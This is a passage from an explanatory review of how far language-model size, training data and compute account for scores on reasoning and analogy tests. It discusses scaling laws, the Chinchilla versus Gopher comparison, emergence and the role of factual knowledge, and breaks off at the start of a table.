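# How far model size and training data explain language models' scores on reasoning tests

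## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training data by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the largest models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. Scores on reasoning tests have risen too. When a newer model outscores an older one, researchers often attribute the difference to the newer model's larger size and the greater amount of text it was trained on.

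In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with human participants on four kinds of analogy problem. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of them but did clearly worse on one, which asks which of two short stories is the better analogy to a third. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the researchers gave it the same stories, and it did better. They conceded that outsiders knew very little about GPT-4, but wrote that its improvement probably stemmed "at least in part from increased scale of both model and training set". They cited OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which OpenAI withholds the model's size, its training compute and the construction of its dataset, on grounds of competition and safety. The explanation may well be right, but the report doesn't contain the evidence to show it.

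Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, used 18 problems from the same set of stories to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. The larger model of each pair scored higher. The researchers attribute this to larger models' ability to "retain and utilize more intricate patterns within their training data". They add that a smaller model might fail at deeper abstractions because of its "limited representational capacity", which is a different reason because it concerns what a model can represent at all, however much text it has read. They also allow that the models may remember the published stories and their answers, which would explain part of the size effect without any reasoning.

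### Three claims that can come apart

The explanation combines three claims. The correlational claim is that larger models score higher. The causal claim is that size, or the amount of training text, produces the higher scores. The knowledge claim is that larger models score higher because they have absorbed more facts and word meanings, which help them with questions that are supposed to test reasoning. Someone can accept one of these claims and still doubt the next.

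The correlational claim needs the least evidence: one set of questions, several models and a reliable count of their parameters. *ADAGE* (2026), a set of analogy tests in several languages, provides this for four families of models. Accuracy generally rose with size within each family, but the gain almost vanished on questions in Amharic, apparently because the models were too weak in the language for size to matter.

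Testing the causal claim requires knowing how the same model would have scored if only its size, or only its data, had changed. The GPT-3 family comes close to showing this for size, because Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text for 300 billion tokens each. The data is therefore unlikely to explain a difference in score between two of those models, though it could help explain one between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

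The knowledge claim requires still more evidence, because a researcher has to measure knowledge separately from reasoning. If larger models score higher because they know more facts, the gap between a small and a large model should shrink on questions that need no facts, and also when the tester gives the small model the facts it lacks. If the gap doesn't change, the larger model is better at something else, such as keeping track of several relations at once.

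Developers have made the knowledge claim themselves. Brown and colleagues found that scores on trivia questions rose smoothly with model size, and suggested that a model's capacity may translate directly into "knowledge" absorbed in its parameters. Trivia questions test knowledge directly, so a more telling case is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. OpenAI states that the smaller model lags on knowledge-related tasks "due to its smaller size". At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 71.5% against the larger model's 80.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the two were nearly level at 91.7% and 92.5%. The knowledge claim predicts this pattern. But at the lowest setting, where the models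 write much less, the AIME gap widened to 37.1% against 50.4%. Size evidently helped with mathematics too, and the smaller model could make up for being smaller by writing more.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, states the claim in its simplest form, which is that the smallest models recognize abstract patterns of relations, such as the tipping point, as well as the largest do, and that size adds knowledge of topics. The central experiment switched off about 4% of the neurons in one model, Qwen3.8-27B. With one set of neurons off, the model could no longer name the pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem but still named ecology as the field. With another set off, it could name the pattern but not the field. The two abilities can therefore be disabled separately, but an experiment on a single model cannot show that large models are ahead of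 small ones because of their knowledge of topics.

### What the test questions look like

A reasoning item is a test question meant to require drawing an inference and not only recalling a fact. Domain knowledge is the facts and word meanings about the subject of a question, as opposed to the procedure for solving it. An analogy item asks for the same relation in new material, and it comes in several formats that call for very different amounts of domain knowledge. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, sort them into symbolic items, which carry almost no meaning, entity-level items, which relate single words, and contextual items, which relate passages of text. The three shortest formats look like this:

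| Format | Item | Answer | What the solver must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-term | planet : sun :: electron : ? | nucleus | the meaning of each word, and what orbits what |
| Letter-string | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | i j k m | the order of the alphabet |
| Matrix | [3] [5] [7] / [1] [3] [5] / [5] [7] [?] | 9 | how to count |

In one story-format item that Inani and colleagues used, a teacher wants a raise. The principal raises his own salary and tells the teachers there is no money left for them, and in revenge she burns down his office. The solver then has to pick the analogous story from two about a sailor named McGhee who wants shore leave. In one, the captain announces a holiday for himself and keeps the crew aboard, and McGhee blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the other, McGhee attacks the cabin out of impatience, and the captain announces his holiday and keeps the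 crew aboard for repairs only afterwards. The two stories share their characters and most of their events, but only in the first does the injustice cause the revenge, as it does in the teacher's story. A solver who matches only words and events therefore can't tell which one is analogous.

Items in the same format can also require different amounts of domain knowledge. Anyone can complete "try is to trying as zoop is to ?", because zoop is a made-up word whose meaning doesn't matter. Petersen and colleagues also describe four-term items that pair drugs with genes, such as bosutinib with ABL1. Solving these requires knowledge of pharmacology. Webb and colleagues tested an intermediate case. They showed GPT-3 the change from "a b c" to "a b d" and asked for the same change to "cold cool warm", for which the answer is "cold cool hot". Both changes move the last member one step along, but the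 second also requires knowing the order of temperature words.

At the far end are items deliberately written so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, wrote 1,364 problems about nonsense syllables and made ten versions of each with different syllables. In a typical problem, COR is the same as WUG, WUG is different from LOM, and the model must decide whether COR is the same as LOM. If a larger model still outscores a smaller one on items like these, the extra facts it knows are a poor explanation for its lead.

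A result from Webb and colleagues shows why the distinction between knowledge and procedure matters. They gave GPT-3 a puzzle from a study of children, which involves moving gumballs to an out-of-reach bowl using objects such as a cane and a cardboard tube. GPT-3 first read an analogous story about a genie moving jewels. When asked, it identified the main correspondences between the story and the puzzle, but the solutions it proposed made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed this to a lack of physical reasoning, not a failure to map the story onto the puzzle. If they are right, a model could do better on this puzzle without getting better at analogy.

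### Size, data and compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. Brown and colleagues estimate it with a short calculation. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters, and this costs about twice as much as the reading did. That brings the total to six operations per parameter per token:

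training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, because attention typically uses less than 10% of the total. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, models that differ greatly in both can use similar amounts of compute. In Brown and colleagues' table, RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model, had 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens, for 4.26 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model had over seven times as many parameters but processed less than a sixth as many tokens, for 4.77 × 10²¹ FLOP.

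The "amount of data" behind GPT-3 can mean the text collected, the text processed in training, or the distinct text the model saw. Webb and colleagues write that GPT-3 learned from a corpus of over 400 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues list five sources that hold 410, 19, 12, 55 and 3 billion tokens, or 499 billion in all, but training stopped after 300 billion. The developers also drew more heavily on the sources they rated higher, so the model saw less than half of the filtered web crawl, the largest source, and went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. In all, it saw roughly 240 billion different tokens. The compute formula uses the 300 billion tokens processed; using 499 billion would inflate the result by two thirds. The knowledge claim is more naturally about the 240 billion distinct tokens, since a model presumably learns less from its third pass through an encyclopedia than from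 its first. None of these counts describes what the text was about, and *ADAGE* attributes as much importance to the composition of training data as to scale.

Model size is also ambiguous. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the network into separate blocks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each layer and uses four per token. It has 116.8 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that compute depends on the number of active parameters, while the capacity to store knowledge depends on the total. The formula above should therefore use the active count, and the claim about knowledge should use the total.

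Ranking models by active rather than total parameters can reverse their order. Raemaekers and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional model that uses all its 70 billion parameters for every token. gpt-oss-120b is larger by total parameters but nearly fourteen times smaller by active parameters.

It also complicates OpenAI's remark that gpt-oss-20b lags because it is smaller. That model has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many in total but only 1.4 times as many active. Yet training it took 2.1 million hours of chip time, almost ten times as much as training gpt-oss-20b. Under the formula, the difference in active parameters is too small to explain that gap. Unless the chips worked much less efficiently on the larger model, it also processed several times as many tokens in training, so its advantage on science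 questions may come as much from extra training as from size.

### Stages of training, and what else can move a score

The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that people rate highly or that are correct.

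Webb and colleagues ran their main tests on text-davinci-003, a descendant of the GPT-3 base model. OpenAI had trained it further on public computer code, then on example prompts and responses, then with reinforcement learning from human ratings. The 300 billion tokens and the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP describe only the base model, and Webb and colleagues give no counts for the later stages. Their comparison with GPT-4 therefore lacks a complete measure of the older model's training and any official measure of the newer model's. Petersen and colleagues list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a number absent from OpenAI's report. Documentation has not improved since. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, describes the documentation of the later models as a scattered mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

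Researchers often fit a statistical model to separate the influences on a score. An explanatory variable is a factor that the statistical model uses to account for differences in scores. For the matrix problems, Webb and colleagues used two: the type of problem, and whether GPT-3 or a person was answering. A study of scale would use parameters, tokens or training compute. A confounder is something that differs along with size or data and also affects the score, so its effect can be mistaken for theirs. Post-training is an obvious candidate. Webb and colleagues tested four variants descended from the same GPT-3 base model. One of them, given extra training on code, did well on matrices and letter strings but scored near chance on four-term verbal analogies, where the original base model had done relatively well.

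## Training experiments that change only size or data

Researchers can avoid confounders like these by training the models themselves. They keep the network design, mixture of text, training procedure and tests the same, and train several models that differ only in their number of parameters or only in their number of training tokens. If the scores differ by more than chance, the change in size or amount of data caused the difference. Brown and colleagues used this design when they trained the eight GPT-3 sizes on the same text.

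A training recipe that suits a small model may not suit a large one, so holding everything else constant can still bias the comparison. Training is also expensive, and most of these experiments use a small fraction of the compute that OpenAI spent on GPT-3 six years ago.

Most of these experiments first measure loss, which is not a reasoning score. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%, because e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

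### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as either quantity grew. When text was plentiful, the curve for size was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a 5% improvement. The exponent for tokens was 0.095, so doubling the text improves the loss by about 6%. Raising only one of the two soon brought diminishing returns. Even so, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers did roughly that. In the two years after GPT-3 the largest conventional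 models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, while the text they read stayed near 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

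Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with the 2020 law to how Kaplan's team trained its models. A training run normally follows a schedule of large adjustments early and small ones at the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and took the loss partway through as the loss of a model trained on less text. But a model stopped partway does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. To test the two laws, Hoffmann and colleagues spent 10²¹ FLOP on each of two models. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the 2020 law recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size their own law recommended. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

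### The loss of two models, worked out

The 2022 formula splits the loss into three parts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second part, the size term, is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third, the data term, is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs.

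The constants that Hoffmann's team published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured points on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The faulty constants recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, even though the team's two other methods pointed to about 20. The new fit also gives about 20:

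L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The law can be applied to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained to test it. For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 482.01 / (70 billion)^0.3478 ≈ 482.01 / 5,915 ≈ 0.081. The data term, based on its 1.4 trillion training tokens, is 2085.43 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658 ≈ 2085.43 / 27,740 ≈ 0.075.

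| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its data term is more than twice its size term, so doubling its text would cut the loss by about 0.030, while doubling its parameters would cut it by only 0.011. Chinchilla is close to balanced, and doubling either would cut its loss by about 0.017. A balanced model is called "compute-optimal" because moving compute between size and text would not lower its loss.

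These numbers are extrapolated well beyond the runs used for the fit, in which the largest model had 16 billion parameters. The difference also looks tiny, since lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.97 raises the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 13.9%.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning problems, they averaged 54.4% and 65.1%. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so parameter count alone can't explain the scores. When a newer model is larger and scores higher, its lead may also come from training on more text.

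Chinchilla's gains over the larger model were uneven. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, its score was 73.2%, up from 63.6%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the score rose only from 79.2% to 80.8%, and on PIQA, which covers physical common sense, both models scored 81.8%. Chinchilla did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Several of these eight tasks are among those that most resemble pure reasoning. Eight tasks out of 119 are too few to support a rule, but they suggest that a higher average can hide lower scores on reasoning tasks.

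The two models also differed in more than size and amount of text. They were trained on slightly different mixtures of the same text, and Chinchilla's training used an improved method for adjusting the parameters, which lowers loss by itself. By the 6 × N × D estimate, Chinchilla used about a sixth more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that training on four times as much text makes it more likely that the training data included some test passages, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of plain text prediction. The comparison also relies on a single training run of each model.

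### Later corrections

The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by as much as 15.2% from those implied by its reported network dimensions. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two tokens per parameter, while many later developers deliberately go far above 20 because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheap to run. A newer model can therefore be smaller than an older one but trained on more data.

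The formula itself has a more serious flaw. Because it adds the size term to the data term, it implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 existing training runs and found that it is false. Raising size and text together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains add up to. Their correction wraps the two terms in one extra exponent, k:

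L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, the new formula is the same as the 2022 formula. On the paper's own runs, the old formula's predictions of loss for the three largest models were off by 5.2% on average, and the new formula's by 0.7%. If size and data interact, part of a newer model's lead comes from neither alone, and dividing that part between them requires an arbitrary choice.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) also question using these formulas to predict loss at much larger scales. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for constants that fit the runs at least as well as the standard method's answer, then extended each curve to 300 times the largest run's compute. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Similarly, the 2022 constants give the loss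 a lower floor and a slower decline than the 2024 refit does, but the two curves are hard to tell apart within the range of the experiments. The claim that size and data lower the loss still holds, but estimates of how much they would lower it at a much larger scale are unreliable.

### Suites that also measure reasoning

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained over 100 models, nearly all with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, on between 10 billion and 320 billion tokens of educational web text. Their largest pretraining run took about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. They gave the base models six multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The 1-billion model averaged about 46% after 20 billion tokens and 52% after 80 billion, then gained less than one point from the next 80 billion. Qi and colleagues report that scores level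 off at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

The 2022 formula gives a reason for the plateau. With the refitted constants, a 1-billion-parameter model has a size term of about 0.36 regardless of how much text it is trained on. Its data term is also about 0.36 at 20 billion tokens but only 0.13 at 320 billion, leaving little room for more text to lower the predicted loss.

*EvoLM* is more useful for the later stages of training. Qi's team trained each model on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked problems and finished with reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems each finished model solved, averaged over two sets of problems in the mathematics column and over four tests of reasoning about code, logic, tables and everyday facts in the other.

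| Parameters | Web text in pretraining | Pretraining compute | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 18.0% | 27.5% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 17.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 20.1% | 28.3% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 15.7% | 28.2% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 27.8% | 29.6% |

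The model with four times the parameters was slightly worse at mathematics at 80 billion tokens but ten points better at 160 billion. At equal compute, the small model trained on more text scored higher. The same experiment can therefore support "size helps" or "size doesn't help", depending on which row of the table is used. Videau's team found the same interaction between size and data in the loss. The result should be read cautiously because the jump from 15.7% to 27.8% is far larger than any other step in the table and rests on two models.

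The table also shows that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better reasoning. The refitted formula predicts a lower loss for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens than for any of the 1-billion-parameter models, yet that model scored lowest in mathematics. Scores on other reasoning rose only two points with eight times the compute.

The kind of text the models were trained on made a bigger difference. Qi and colleagues started with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. When they fine-tuned it as usual without further training, it scored 6% on a set of grade-school word problems. When they first trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of mathematical text and 8 billion of the original web text, it scored 21%. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), raising the training text from 125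 billion to 1 trillion tokens improved scores on similar word problems only marginally, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of good mathematical text in the mixture. Adding more of the same text can therefore have a very different effect from adding text relevant to the test.

Scores on other tests do keep rising as models train on more general text, but more and more slowly. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) gives scores for models of one size, trained on a mixture of text and multimodal data, at a dozen points between 25 billion and 300 billion tokens. The gains on HellaSwag were as follows.

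| Tokens | HellaSwag score | Gain per extra billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 billion | 51.7% to 59.8% | 0.32 points |
| 50 to 100 billion | 59.8% to 66.9% | 0.14 points |
| 100 to 200 billion | 66.9% to 70.3% | 0.03 points |
| 200 to 300 billion | 70.3% to 71.6% | 0.01 points |

Any power law predicts that each extra billion tokens will add less than the last. Here the gain from each doubling also shrank, from 8.1 points to 7.1 and then 3.4.

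Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best balance between model size and amount of training text depends on the skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, giving larger models less text within each level. The best balance for factual questions used a larger model and less text than the best balance for programming tasks, which the team used as a stand-in for reasoning.

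Roberts and colleagues then checked whether factual questions favored larger models than code did because the training mixture held almost three times as much factual text as code. They varied the share of each at their smallest compute level. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for both factual questions and code, but at equal shares the best size was still larger for factual questions. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

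This is good evidence for one part of the knowledge claim, that extra parameters are especially useful for holding facts, but it fits the rest of the claim less well. If size mainly adds knowledge, and the ability closest to reasoning gains more from additional text, then size is a less obvious explanation for better reasoning scores. This argument depends heavily on whether programming is a fair stand-in for reasoning. Roberts's team chose programming partly to avoid having to define reasoning, and nobody has shown that scores on analogy tests respond to size and data as coding scores do.

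### From smooth loss to sudden scores

A reasoning test marks an answer right or wrong, and this alone can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 3% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Someone who saw only these models' final scores might conclude that the ability appeared between the second and the third. Multiple choice can have a similar effect, because the probability a model gives to the right option may rise for a long time before it exceeds the probability of the most likely wrong one.

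In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have but small ones lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Researchers have since disputed whether these abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how the tests are scored. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) cite work on both sides in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent emergence can be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some sudden changes are real and occur when a model's loss passes a threshold.

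Krajewski's team, at Apple, supply some of the best controlled evidence on this. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters, varying size and text separately, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. A single smooth formula described the scores:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and C is training compute. The ten-step example shows why a formula of this shape might work. If a model must get k steps right, each with probability p, then Q = p^k, so −log Q is k times −log p. The error per step, −log p, falls smoothly with compute, as loss does, and it still does so when multiplied by k.

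The resulting score follows a smooth S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle. If α is 0.25, every sixteenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so a score of 2% would rise to 14%, 38%, 61% and 78% over four such increases. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants on smaller runs and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. Their predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error among the twelve tests was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

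They also fitted a version with separate terms for model size and amount of training text, using the 2022 loss formula without the floor E. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by 1.8 points on average. In these controlled experiments, increasing either size or data raised scores on the tests used, including on science and mathematics questions, at the scales studied.

This supports the view that emergence mostly results from how tests are scored, but doesn't prove it. When fitting the compute formula, Krajewski's team left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing because those scores were too noisy. An ability would first appear in that range, so the fit could miss it.

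Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Models of every size went through the same phases. Their predictions first tracked how common each word is, then which words tend to follow one another, then longer and longer sequences. Larger models moved further away from the simplest patterns. Three simple quantities (a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. This suggests that larger models go further through the same learning process. But the study measured word prediction, so some narrower skill could still change abruptly, and it cites research that found such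 changes inside particular parts of a network.

Size or compute could still have caused the gain, whichever side is right. The outcome of the dispute affects how impressive a jump in score is, because a model that goes from 35% to 60% on a multi-step test may have improved only modestly on each step.

### An experiment in which larger models reasoned worse

In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, so the models knew only what the researchers gave them. The training data was a knowledge graph, a collection of three-part facts such as "DC, is the capital of, USA". The researchers replaced all the names with random codes so that the models could not use the meanings of words. They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it. For example, if A is B's father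 and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. Each question had ten options, and the models answered without writing out any steps.

Wang's team first used a graph of 310,116 real facts about 14,505 people, places and things. As models grew, their loss on the training facts kept falling, but their loss on unseen facts fell and then rose, and accuracy dropped slightly for the largest models. This is usually called overfitting, where a model memorises its examples at the expense of the rules that connect them. The team then generated artificial graphs to change one property at a time. With enough training, the best model size settled at a fixed value for each graph. More facts or more types of relation raised that size, while more rules made almost no difference.

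Wang and colleagues found that the best model size rose roughly in line with graph search entropy, their measure of how much there is to explore in the graph. Each additional bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, so a model could reason reliably over only about 0.008 bits per parameter. They compare this with an earlier estimate, by other researchers, that a model can store about 2 bits of fact per parameter. The two teams measure information in different ways, so the figures are not quite comparable, but taken at face value they would mean that reasoning over facts takes about 250 times as many parameters as memorising them.

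The result shows that a larger model does not necessarily reason better when the training data stays the same. World knowledge does not easily explain the result, because the models had none beyond the graph. For each graph, the data limited how well the models could reason, and neither more parameters nor longer training raised that limit.

Wang and colleagues' finding does not show that commercial models are too large. They trained their models on the real graph about 30 times over, whereas Hoffmann's team used most of their text about once or less. Facts also recur many times in ordinary text, as Wang and colleagues reply, but in different words, which may discourage the memorising that identical copies invite. Under their own rule, the best size also grows with the complexity of the data, as given by its search entropy, and nobody has measured that for the web. In a later version of the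 paper, they say more mildly that a smaller model, given enough training, can match the best reasoning of a larger one on the same graph, and that the "optimal" size is the smallest that does so.

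## Does more text bring knowledge, and does knowledge improve reasoning?

The models that learned from knowledge graphs had no knowledge of the world. Commercial models have a great deal, and according to the knowledge claim, this is why the larger ones do better on reasoning tests. For the claim to be true, training at a larger scale must give a model more facts, and having more facts must make it better at drawing inferences. The evidence for the first condition is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker, partly because "knowledge" can mean either knowing facts or knowing how to do something.

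If both links hold, size should help most on questions that need facts. Testing this requires separating those questions from ones that need reasoning. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate them by how much a model must change information to answer. Recalling a fact requires little or no change, while reasoning requires combining or transforming information, for example by calculating or comparing. They sorted 24 sets of test questions this way, but they treat the labels as a matter of degree because many sets need both.

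### Larger models recall more facts

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 open models with 135 million to 33 billion parameters. It measured recall of facts with TriviaQA, without the supporting documents, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. It measured linguistic competence with tests of vocabulary, grammar and meaning. It then averaged each model's scores within each group of tests and fitted a straight line to the averages against the logarithm of model size.

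Model size explained 81% of the variance in the models' scores on recalled facts, but only about half on linguistic competence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores rose with the logarithm of parameter count at slopes of 0.059 for facts and 0.029 for language. The logarithm appears to be the natural one, since refitting the published scores that way reproduces the first slope. Doubling a model's parameters therefore goes with about 4 extra points out of 100 on recalled facts (0.059 × ln 2 ≈ 0.041) and about 2 on language.

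This is what the knowledge claim predicts, but the language average hides large differences between tests. On the grammar test, the smallest model already scored 79% and the largest scored 83%, so there was little room for size to make a difference. On the vocabulary test, many models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tests of meaning come closest to reasoning. One of them, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score 33%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose from 39% on MNLI at 0.5 billion parameters to 73% at 33 billion, and the same two models scored 13% and 62% on TriviaQA. Between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI rose from 48% to 61% on MNLI and from 38% to 74% on TriviaQA. Both families improved more on TriviaQA's factual questions than on MNLI, but their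 MNLI gains were still considerable.

Collado-Montañez and colleagues also gave the models passages that contained the information they needed. Even with these passages, Qwen2.5 scores on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, rose from 62% to 87% as the models grew. This suggests that missing facts are not the only reason small models lag. The average score on the tests with passages levelled off as models grew, which the researchers take as a sign that the ability these tests measure stops improving at some size. However, much of the levelling comes from a single test, MultiRC, on which the Qwen2.5 scores fell from 40% to 14%.

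The regression has no variable for training text, so it can't separate size from data. Some of its exceptions suggest that data matters. Falcon3 10B answered 19% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, while Google's Gemma 2 answered 51% with a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla is better evidence that more text adds facts, because it trained on more text than the larger Gopher and recalled more trivia.

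Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, suggests why factual knowledge should depend on model size more than reasoning does. A model cannot work out the founding year of an obscure contest from other facts, so it has to store it, and storage takes parameters. A procedure, such as parsing a question or solving an equation, is more like a compact program, which developers can fit into fewer parameters as their methods improve. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 91% of the variance in their scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points.

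Part of that fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Each tier consists of questions that one reference model answered and the next smaller one did not, and Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions on which a smaller reference model beat a larger one. Li's analysis of existing tests doesn't have this problem because it uses scores that developers had published for open models of known size.

| Test | Content | Models | Variance explained by size | Change per month at the same size |
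|---|---|---|---|---|
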